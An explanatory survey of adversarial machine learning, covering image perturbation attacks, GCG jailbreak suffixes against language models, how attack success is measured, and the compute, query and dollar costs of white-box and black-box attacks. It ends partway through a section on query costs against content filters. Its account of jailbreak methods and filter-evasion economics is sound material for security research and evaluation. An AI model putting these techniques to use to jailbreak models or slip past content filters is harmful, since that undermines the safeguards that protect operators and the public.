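# Adversarial Examples in Practice: What Attacks and Adversarial Training Cost, and Whether Laboratory Results Carry Over to Deployed Systems

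## What are adversarial examples, and how is their cost counted?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. It is usually an ordinary input with a small change, such as faint noise over a photograph, a sticker on a road sign, or some odd characters at the end of a typed request. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces early cases to spam filters in 2004 and dates effective attacks on neural networks to 2013. Researchers have since written thousands of papers on the subject. How much the attacks matter in practice depends a good deal on their cost, which depends on what one counts.

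The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern of noise to a photograph, changing each pixel value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the label from GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

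In text, the alteration is easy to see. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes adding a suffix of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, to requests that a chatbot normally refuses. A search program chose the tokens, and the request itself stayed the same. Vicuna, a small open model, then complied with 99 of 100 harmful requests. That result is for a 2023 model and is weak evidence about today's commercial products, but the search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is still a reference point. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a test case for how researchers compare attacks.

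### Budget, access and the gradient step

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. For images, it normally applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker may change every value by up to ε. Papers use different scales for ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, count pixel values from 0 to 255 and keep ε to 16 in most of their experiments, because people see such a change as slight noise if they see it at all. Goodfellow and colleagues allow 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 for handwritten digits, which would be about 64 out of 255. They argue that this is acceptable because a digit's pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the result. For a text suffix, the nearest equivalent to ε is the number of tokens.

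Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes can be enough. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, and the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n even though the budget ε stays fixed, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

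To find which way to change each pixel, the attacker needs the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the model's error would change if each input value rose slightly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Each input sent to the attacked model is a query. Under NIST's definition, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, fall between the two. An attacker without the weights can also build the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker does have, and hope for transfer, meaning that the attack also works on the hidden model.

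The cheapest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, y the correct label and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so each pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. The attack takes one forward pass (running the model from input to output) and one backward pass (working back from the loss to the gradient).

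Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller portions:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y))]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, α is the size of one step, and the projection Π pulls the result back inside the budget. Under a per-pixel limit, Π clips each pixel. For example, if a pixel started at 100 with ε = 16 and a step takes it to 117, Π sets it to 116. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD the standard attack, prints the formula with the gradient at the original x. In practice, attackers recompute the gradient at x(t), as Kurakin and colleagues wrote in their earlier version.

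Repeating the gradient step takes more computation and usually works better. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step and chose the number of steps by a rule that gives 20 for ε = 16, so the attack needs 20 gradients at that ε instead of one. On 50,000 images, the single step halved the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 at the smallest ε they tried, and the repeated version lowered accuracy more than the single step did for every ε below 48. There seems to be a limit to how strong such attacks can get, though. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no extreme outliers. From experiments on two small image collections, they conjecture that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better. This does not rule out a rare input with a much higher loss that gradients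 fail to find.

### What the attacker aims for

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. Kurakin and colleagues point out that on ImageNet, which has many image classes, the model may merely mistake one breed of sled dog for another. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the outcome, called the pre-configured target, before the optimisation starts.

The simplest target is a class, and Kurakin and colleagues picked the one that the model found least likely for each image. To lower the loss for that wrong label, the attacker sets y to the chosen class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, leaving the rest of the formula unchanged.

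The target can also be another image. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a method by Sabour and colleagues that starts from a source image I_s and a guide image I_g and looks for an image I that solves

minimise ‖φ_k(I) − φ_k(I_g)‖², with every pixel of I within δ of I_s

where φ_k(I) stands for the numbers that layer k of the network computes from I, and δ is the budget under another name. To a person the result still looks like the source, while inside the model it resembles the guide. This suits systems that compare such internal numbers and have no fixed list of classes, as face recognition often does.

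For language models, Zou and colleagues target only the opening of the answer, a short phrase that agrees to the request and repeats its subject. A model that has begun to comply tends to continue. They did not prescribe a whole harmful text because many different answers would serve the attacker, and a prescribed text fits only one request. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins with the chosen phrase.

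Tokens are discrete, so the attacker cannot adjust them slightly, as they could with pixels. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements for each position in the suffix. It then picks a random batch from the shortlists, runs a forward pass on each candidate, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process. A GCG step therefore needs one forward pass per candidate, whereas a PGD step on an image needs only one in total. Zou and colleagues call these forward evaluations by far the dominant part of GCG's computation.

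A pre-configured target only approximates what the attacker wants. A model can begin by agreeing and then produce nothing useful, or it can do the harm without printing the target phrase. Stricter targets tend to produce lower scores. Zou and colleagues' attack on Vicuna succeeded in 88 of 100 cases when the output had to match a prescribed string exactly, and in 99 of 100 when any harmful compliance counted.

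### Training against attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against itself. At each stage, the developer attacks the current model, attaches the correct labels to the altered inputs and adjusts the weights so that the model gets them right, then repeats the process with the adjusted model. Formally, the training minimises the loss under the worst change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it in 2014 with FGSM on handwritten digits, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A decade later, NIST still lists the method among the most promising defences but warns that it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

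The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack within a stated budget. It depends on the attacker as much as on the model. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, against a many-step white-box attack, and 64% when the attacker had to rely on transfer. Researchers therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence being tested. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones.

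### What counts as a success

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success, so it depends mostly on that definition. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes ASR as typically a proportion of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues object that, in chatbot tests, ASR is usually the share of goals the attacker reached, regardless of how many attempts each goal took.

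In a hypothetical example of the difference, an attacker tries each of 100 forbidden requests ten times on a chatbot, with a new random alteration each time. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success.

- Per attempt, the ASR is 10%.
- Per input after ten attempts, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.
- Per whole system, suppose that the company behind the chatbot also runs a filter that recognises nine out of ten harmful answers and closes the account at the first one, and that the attacker opens one new account per request. In the 65 cases where the model gives way, the filter lets only about one first success in ten through. The ASR is 6.5%.

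The attack and the model are the same in all three lines. The middle line also assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. If ten of the requests always worked and the other ninety never did, the success rate per attempt would still be 10%, but ten attempts at each request would succeed on no more requests than one attempt would.

Published comparisons mix these counts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG on the same version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. The study counted its own method as successful on a request if any of 392 sampled answers passed, but it gave GCG only one answer per request. A method with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers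 more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful, although no attack in the usual sense had been used.

A person or a program also has to judge each answer. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful when the output contains none of about thirty stock phrases, mostly apologies and refusals, so a page of nonsense counts as a success. Better judges also make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes for one system and undercounts them for the other.

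For machines that act in the physical world, the count per system matters most. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines success at that level as a model error that passes through the other components and causes the whole system to fail. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed altered stop signs from earlier studies, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and fed the resulting detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The most effective sign had an attack success rate of 71.2% against the detector alone, but the car ran none of the stop signs in ten runs at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 miles per hour).

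The 71.2% and the zero both need careful interpretation. The 71.2% is the average rate of missed detections over nine distance bands, and this detector found no stop sign beyond 20 metres even when the sign was unaltered. An unaltered sign would score about 66% by the same arithmetic. The zero applies to the original attack, which Wang and colleagues later redesigned around the car's braking distance, raising the rate of violations by around 70%. Their result is evidence against relying on success rates for single components, but it does not show that cars are safe from altered signs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still cites it as a reason to test on real hardware.

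### The units of cost

Studies state the cost of an attack or a defence in units that do not convert neatly into one another.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes | Runs of the model from input to output, and back from the loss to the gradient | The size of the model; one pass through a large language model costs far more than one through a digit classifier |
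| FLOPs (floating-point operations) | Single arithmetic operations on the chip | Memory traffic, idle time and price |
| Queries | Inputs sent to the attacked model | Work on the attacker's own machines, fees, and the risk of a closed account |
| GPU-hours | Hours of use of one graphics processor | The generation of the chip, and often the failed runs before the one in the paper |
| Dollars | Rent for chips or fees for queries, at the prices of one date | Later price changes and, as a rule, salaries |
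| Person-days | Human working time | Skill; an expert's day and a beginner's day count the same |

A single query can involve many forward passes or none. A language model runs one forward pass for each token it generates, so a query can take hundreds. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that the model is one component of a larger system, and that a network intrusion detector may filter out known attacks by their signatures before any model receives them. They add that some commercial systems charge a fee or cap the number of queries, and that in others the attacker gets an answer late or never. It is therefore hard to tell from a count of 10,000 queries alone whether an attacker could send them.

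Labour, counted in person-days, is the cost that studies of algorithms most easily omit, and it may be the largest. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos as saying that computing an adversarial example costs a criminal little compared with engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable mark. That is one practitioner's opinion, given on Twitter in 2022. Defenders have labour costs too. Apruzzese and colleagues count implementation, periodic evaluation and maintenance, as well as computing, among the costs of a countermeasure.

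The cost of a success also depends on how success is measured. Suppose each attempt in the invented chatbot case costs one cent and the attacker moves on to the next request after a success. On average, a success then costs ten cents against the bare model and one dollar against the whole product, where the attacker also has nine accounts closed per success.

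## How much compute does an attack take when the attacker has the model?

An attacker who has a model's weights can build the attack on rented hardware without querying anyone else's system. Renting the hardware costs a tiny fraction of a cent for an attack on an image classifier. An attack on a language model costs thousands of times more, though still only cents for small open models.

### An attack on one image

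A common setting for PGD is 40 steps. Each step takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and a backward pass needs about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio for language models. The attack therefore takes 40 × (1 + 2) = 120 forward-pass equivalents. An attacker can reduce this by skipping the gradients for the weights, which only training needs and which take up about half the work in an ordinary backward pass. The total is then closer to 80.

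ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier that researchers still use for comparison, needs about 4.1 billion multiplications and as many additions to process one 224-by-224-pixel image. Each forward pass therefore takes 8.2 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs), and 120 forward passes take 984 billion, or about one trillion (one TFLOP).

The time this takes depends on how well the program keeps the chip busy. The price-comparison site GPU Hunt lists 362 trillion operations per second for the L40S, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. That is a peak for low-precision arithmetic, and real programs stay well below it. If the attacker works on many images at once and reaches a tenth of the peak, one image takes 0.027 seconds. The cloud provider Nebius lists the L40S from $1.55 per hour on demand in its *AI Cloud pricing*, so one dollar pays for attacks on about 85,000 images.

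Attacking a single image uses the chip inefficiently, because the 40 steps must run one after another. Even if the attack took a full second, it would cost about 0.04 cents.

### Why testing a defence costs more

An attacker can stop at the first altered image that works, but someone testing a defence wants to know whether any attack within the perturbation budget works. A failed PGD run may only mean that PGD was too weak, so evaluators run several attacks. AutoAttack, the usual suite, applies four in turn: two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions, an attack that searches for the nearest boundary between classes, and one that uses only the model's outputs. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed.

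*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute attacks take on 30 defended image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. It counts each forward or backward pass as one query, so 40-step PGD takes 80 queries per image. AutoAttack took between 183 and 7,566 queries per image. The tests covered three ways of limiting the perturbation: the largest change to any one pixel value, the sum of all changes, and their Euclidean length.

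The number of passes AutoAttack needs per image rises almost linearly with robust accuracy, so stronger defences take much more compute to test. It needed about 190 passes per image when the attack succeeded on every image, and 7,566 when 77% of the images withstood it. Extending the line suggests that an image that withstands all four of AutoAttack's attacks takes nearly 10,000 passes.

The cost is still small for a laboratory. Under the per-pixel limit, the ImageNet model that required the most passes took 5,347 per image. If half of them were backward passes, the same test on a ResNet-50 would take about 66 TFLOPs per image. At a tenth of its peak speed, the L40S would test 1,000 images in half an hour, for about 80 cents. Such costs become serious when a developer repeats an attack on every image throughout training.

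AutoAttack's users cannot set its cost in advance. Scionis and colleagues built alternatives for fixed budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. The attacks in their pool look for the smallest change that fools the model, so one run yields a whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, where AutoAttack gives one point. A greedy program then assembles the ensemble. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly buys the extra passes with the highest return:

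gain = (score with the extra passes − present score) / number of extra passes

The score measures how close the ensemble's curve comes to the best curve that the whole pool can produce, averaged over 17 models.

On 13 other models, the 12,000-pass ensembles usually came at least as close to that best curve as AutoAttack did. They did so on 10 models under the per-pixel limit, 12 under the Euclidean limit and all 13 under the limit on the sum of changes. For this comparison, Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten values of ε and join the points with straight lines. At the single ε that published rankings use for the per-pixel limit, AutoAttack led by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and the ensembles matched or beat it on 5 of the 13 models. AutoAttack also needed at most 6,691 passes there, so an evaluator who wants only the result at that ε has little reason to switch to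 the ensembles.

Tripling the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 passes also brought little under the per-pixel limit, raising the average score from 99.29% to 99.57%. Because extra passes can lower a model's measured robustness but never raise it, a developer can reject a new defence after 4,000 passes if its curve already lies below that of an established defence tested with 12,000. The budgets exclude the compute used to choose the ensembles, which required Scionis and colleagues to run every attack in the pool on the 17 models.

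### Why text is more expensive

Because tokens are discrete, GCG can use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, and it has to run the model on every candidate it tries. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the gradient estimates the effect of small changes to those numbers. Swapping in a different token can change them a lot, and the gradient's estimate is often wrong for large changes.

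Ehghaghi and colleagues used a version of the attack with a 20-token suffix. It uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacements for each token, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. Each step tries 128 of these and keeps the best. Without the gradient, there would be at least 600,000 swaps to choose from, since vocabularies start at about 30,000 tokens.

A PGD step costs three forward-pass equivalents. A GCG step costs 131, of which 128 are for the candidates and three for the gradient, including an allowance for the extra work that tokens cause. The passes are also much larger. For a language model, the usual approximation is

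FLOPs per forward pass ≈ 2 · N · L

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, in the model) and L the number of tokens. With 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens, one forward pass takes 1.4 TFLOPs, which is more than the complete 40-step attack on ResNet-50. One GCG step on that model takes about 183 TFLOPs, as much as 186 of those image attacks.

GCG is only one way to attack a language model. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare it with two cheaper ones that need no gradients. A template attack, JailBroken, wraps the request in one of eight ready-made disguises, chosen at random for each attempt. A rewriting attack, PAIR, has a second language model rephrase the request after each failure. In all three cases another model, the judge, reads the answer and decides whether the attempt succeeded. The cost of one attempt is

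- for templates: 2·N_M·L_gen + 2·N_J·L_J
- for rewriting: the same plus 2·N_A·L_A
- for GCG: 131·2·N_M·L_opt + 2·N_M·L_gen + 2·N_J·L_J

N_M, N_J and N_A are the parameter counts of the attacked model, the judge and the rewriting model. The lengths are L_gen for the answer, L_J for the text the judge reads, L_A for the text the rewriting model reads and writes, and L_opt for the request with its suffix. The formulas leave out human labour, including the work of inventing the templates.

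### Ten models and three attacks

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran these attacks on ten open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from two benchmarks, HarmBench with 200 and JailbreakBench with 100. Each attack had up to ten attempts per request and stopped at the first success, and each run was repeated with ten random seeds. The main measure is the compute needed for 50% risk:

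C@0.5 = the smallest C̄(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5

Here λ is the number of attempts allowed, R(λ) is the share of requests that succeed within λ attempts, and C̄(λ) is the average compute spent per request within that limit. The table gives C@0.5 in TFLOPs on HarmBench, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets. "Not reached" means fewer than half the requests succeeded within ten attempts.

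| Model | GCG | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu3 8B, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu3 8B, SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu3 8B, DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
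| Tulu3 8B, RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3, 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The tenth model, Qwen3-8B, served only as the target of a transfer test.

On Qwen2.5-7B with HarmBench requests, GCG needed about ten times as much compute as rewriting and more than seventeen times as much as templates, yet after ten attempts it had succeeded less often than either. Figures for the same model on JailbreakBench were similar, at 482.0 TFLOPs for GCG, 48.3 for rewriting and 23.2 for templates. JailbreakBench takes some of its requests from HarmBench, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent benchmarks would be.

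Model size mattered mainly for GCG. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose twentyfold for GCG and 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against gradient attacks, which take a lot of compute, and hardly at all against attacks that take little. But much of the twentyfold rise occurs because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass takes about 15 times as much compute even if the attack succeeds at the same step. Success rates are better evidence that the larger model resists GCG more, since GCG's rate fell from 99% to 73% while the rate for templates barely changed.

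The absolute totals may be unreliable because they do not match the text lengths given in the same paper. A judge with 8 billion parameters that reads about 2,000 tokens uses 32 TFLOPs per verdict, yet the reported total for the whole template attack on the smallest model is 8.2 TFLOPs. Ten answers from that model, at the longest average length reported, would take only 3.2 TFLOPs, so the total must include some judging, but less than the formula implies. At the same lengths, 399.7 TFLOPs would cover only about two GCG steps on the 7B model. Either many requests succeeded almost at once or the real texts were shorter than stated.

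The judge also distorts the comparison between model sizes. It uses about the same amount of compute whichever model is attacked, and it accounts for most of the template attack's total on the smallest model. An attacker who reads the answers personally doesn't need the judge, so the compute for their template attack grows faster with model size than the 2.8-fold figure suggests, although it starts very low.

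### More training did not always raise the price

The four Tulu3 models come from successive stages of one training process. The base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers. Next, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on tasks whose results a program can check.

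SFT brought the largest gain in resistance, and the later stages reversed part of it. Neither GCG nor rewriting reached 50% risk on the SFT model, but both did after DPO. Rewriting was still the more dangerous of the two on the SFT model, where it gained seven times as much risk per unit of compute as GCG. RLVR further weakened the model against templates, raising their success rate from 67% to 90% of requests. For GCG, the small difference between DPO and RLVR is within the margin of error and reverses on JailbreakBench. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits to preference data with few attacks in it, and that RLVR's pass-or-fail rewards can displace careful refusals, but they did not test either explanation.

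Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training, shows a sharper trade-off. Rewriting took 43% more compute and succeeded on 75% of requests, down from 98%. GCG became easier, and its success rate rose from 36% to 67%, probably because the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings that no person would write. The protection also varied by subject. With templates, reaching 50% risk on the SafeRL model took about five times as much compute for harassment, the highest category, as for cybercrime, the lowest. In cybercrime and illegal activities, an attacker gained more per unit of compute on the SafeRL model than on the ordinary one.

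For the transfer test, Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on a surrogate and tried them on Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The paper gives the surrogate as Tulu3-8B-DPO in the description of the set-up, but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results table and the discussion. Qwen2.5-0.5B is probably correct, since it appears in several places. The discrepancy matters because a GCG step takes 16 times as much compute on Tulu3-8B-DPO as on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

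### From GPU-hours to cents

The running times give a firmer basis for a price than the FLOP totals. On one L40S, a GCG run over 200 HarmBench requests took 3 to 10 hours, depending on the size of the model. That is 54 to 180 seconds per request. Template and rewriting runs took half an hour to an hour, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. Nebius bills GPU time by the second, so at $1.55 per hour these times convert directly:

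| Attack | Time per request | Price per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, fastest runs | 54 seconds | 2.3 cents |
| GCG, slowest runs | 180 seconds | 7.8 cents |
| Templates or rewriting | 9 to 18 seconds | 0.4 to 0.8 cents |

These prices are per attempted request. If GCG took the full 180 seconds per request on Qwen2.5-7B, with its 73% success rate, each success would cost just under 11 cents. The prices exclude the minutes needed to rent the machine and load the model.

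They also show that such attacks use the hardware inefficiently. By the formula, ten full GCG steps on an 8B model take roughly 2,500 TFLOPs, which an L40S running at peak speed would finish in about seven seconds. If the slowest runs were those on the largest models, the chip ran at no more than about 4% of its peak. At 4% of peak, the ResNet-50 attack would cost two and a half times the earlier estimate, and a dollar would pay for about 34,000 images.

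Hardware prices vary just as much. In March 2026, GPU Hunt listed an interruptible L40S at $0.26 per hour, a sixth of the Nebius price. For versions of the faster H100, Nebius charges $4.50 per hour and Runpod, another provider, charges $2.89. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The same percentage rise would increase the cost of a 7.8-cent attack to almost 11 cents.

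The limit of ten attempts probably affects the results more than any of these prices. A GCG step replaces at most one token, so ten steps leave at least half of the 20-token suffix unchanged. Zou and colleagues ran GCG for hundreds of steps. At the speeds in this study, 500 steps would take at least 45 minutes to two and a half hours per request and cost about $1.20 to $3.90. "Not reached" in the table therefore means only that GCG failed within a small fraction of its normal running time. Ehghaghi and colleagues also did not test attacks adapted to a particular defence or attacks on closed commercial models. For larger open models, the formula gives a cost per step proportional to the number of parameters, but it cannot predict how many steps such a model would withstand.

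## How many queries does an attack take when the model is hidden?

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights has to learn from its outputs, so the main limit is the number of queries rather than computation. Getting any wrong label from an undefended research model takes tens to hundreds of queries if the model returns scores, and hundreds to thousands if it returns only labels, which reveal less. Forcing a particular wrong label can take millions of queries.

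### Working from scores

If the model returns scores, the attacker can use queries to make a finite-difference estimate of the gradient. They raise one pixel value slightly and query the model, lower it slightly and query again, then divide the difference between the scores by the difference between the two pixel values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so at two queries for each, one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and 40 steps of PGD would take more than 21 million.

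Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut this down with natural evolution strategies (NES), which changes all the pixels at once:

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ uᵢ · [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)]

Here uᵢ is one of n patterns of random noise, σ is a small number that scales the noise down, and P is the score of the class the attacker wants. The more a pattern changes the score, the more weight it gets in the sum. The result g is only a rough estimate of the gradient, but PGD can use it in place of the real one. Each estimate takes 50 queries (25 patterns, each added once and subtracted once).

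Tests of the method used Inception v3, a random target class for each image, and ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 out of 255.

| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

If only the top class is visible, the target class normally doesn't appear in the answer. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target class and gradually blends in the original image, keeping the target as the top class throughout. Because the model returns no scores, the attack estimates them by making 50 copies of the image with random noise and counting how many are still classified as the target, so each NES estimate takes 2,500 queries instead of 50. The last row is based on 100 images, and the other two on 1,000 each.

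Ilyas and colleagues also used twice the ε to make Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, label a photograph of skiers as a dog. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this one image took about 20,000 queries.

Other attacks do not use a gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) picks a random direction from a fixed set and either adds it to the image or subtracts it. The program is fewer than 20 lines long. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also searches at random, but with changes that suit image classifiers. It first covers the image with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, that shift each colour up or down by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour in it up or down by ε, and queries the model. The attack keeps the square if it narrows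 the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, and discards it otherwise. The squares start at about 50 pixels across in a 224-pixel image and shrink on a fixed schedule.

With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, another older classifier. It failed on at most 0.3% of images. On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. When Andriushchenko and colleagues independently altered the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401 queries. They attribute the square's advantage to the small square filters that such networks use to process an image.

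Square Attack needed 197 queries on Inception v3, about a fifth of the 957 that an earlier attack with the same aim needed on average. Comparing it with the attack that took 11,550 queries would overstate the progress, because Square Attack had the easier goal of producing any wrong class.

### Working from labels

A label changes only when the image crosses the boundary between two classes, so an attacker who sees nothing else has to find that boundary and move along it. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced, is the usual reference. *Back in Black* (2021) sets out its main steps:

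1. Add random noise to the image until the label changes.
2. Find the boundary between the noisy image and the original by binary search: test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change of label, and repeat.
3. From the point on the boundary, send n copies, each shifted slightly in a random direction rᵢ. Set zᵢ to +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is still the original one. The average of zᵢ·rᵢ estimates the direction that leads away from the original class.
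4. Move in that direction, search back towards the original image for the boundary, and continue from there.

The model mislabels the altered image from the first step, and each round of queries should bring that image closer to the original. The attack's query count therefore means little without the size of the remaining change.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, compared five such attacks on ResNet-50 at fixed limits on the size of the change to the image. HopSkipJump took a median of 1,752 queries to reach a Euclidean distance of 10, which is an average change of about 7 out of 255 per pixel value. It took 3,591 to bring every pixel value within 8 out of 255 of the original. RayS, which was built for per-pixel limits, needed only 328 to do the same. The Boundary Attack of 2017, the first attack of this kind, originally used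 more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

Newer attacks get closer to the original image with the same number of queries. In tests reported in *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025), HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 2.24 on an ImageNet classifier with the equivalent of roughly 6,700 queries, while CGBA, an attack from 2023, reached 1.21. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports its clearest advantage when few queries are allowed. But one version of its attack uses about 15 queries per image for preparation, or 25 against a defended model, and does worse when the limit is below 20. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) claim better efficiency than 13 earlier methods but still call the number of queries "prohibitive" for practical use.

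### Money and time

The table converts these query counts into money and time. In 2018, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for its nudity detector after the first 2,500, according to Ilyas and colleagues. The table applies that price to every query. It calculates time from a hypothetical limit of ten queries a second and, for comparison, from X's 2024 limit of 2,400 posts a day per account.

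| Attack on one image | Queries | Fee | Time at 10 a second | Time at 2,400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, any wrong class | 197 | $0.47 | 20 seconds | 2 hours |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong class | 1,752 | $4.20 | 3 minutes | 18 hours |
| NES, chosen class, all scores | 11,550 | $28 | 19 minutes | 5 days |
| NES, chosen class, top score | 49,624 | $119 | 83 minutes | 21 days |
| NES, chosen class, label only | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 3 days | 3 years |

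The fees are out of date, but they are proportional to the price. Even the 47 cents in the first row is about 40,000 times the cost of a 40-step PGD attack on rented hardware. The fees in most rows still wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but a daily limit might.

Real services also accept only ordinary image files, in which the smallest possible change to a pixel value is 1/255 of its range. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that many label-based attacks rely on much smaller changes and must be modified before they work on a commercial product.

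### Why some queries cost more

A content filter exists to catch the very images that the attacker is sending. If someone is trying to get a pornographic picture past a social network, a query that the filter passes costs almost nothing, but one that it flags may count towards a ban. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose to measure

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

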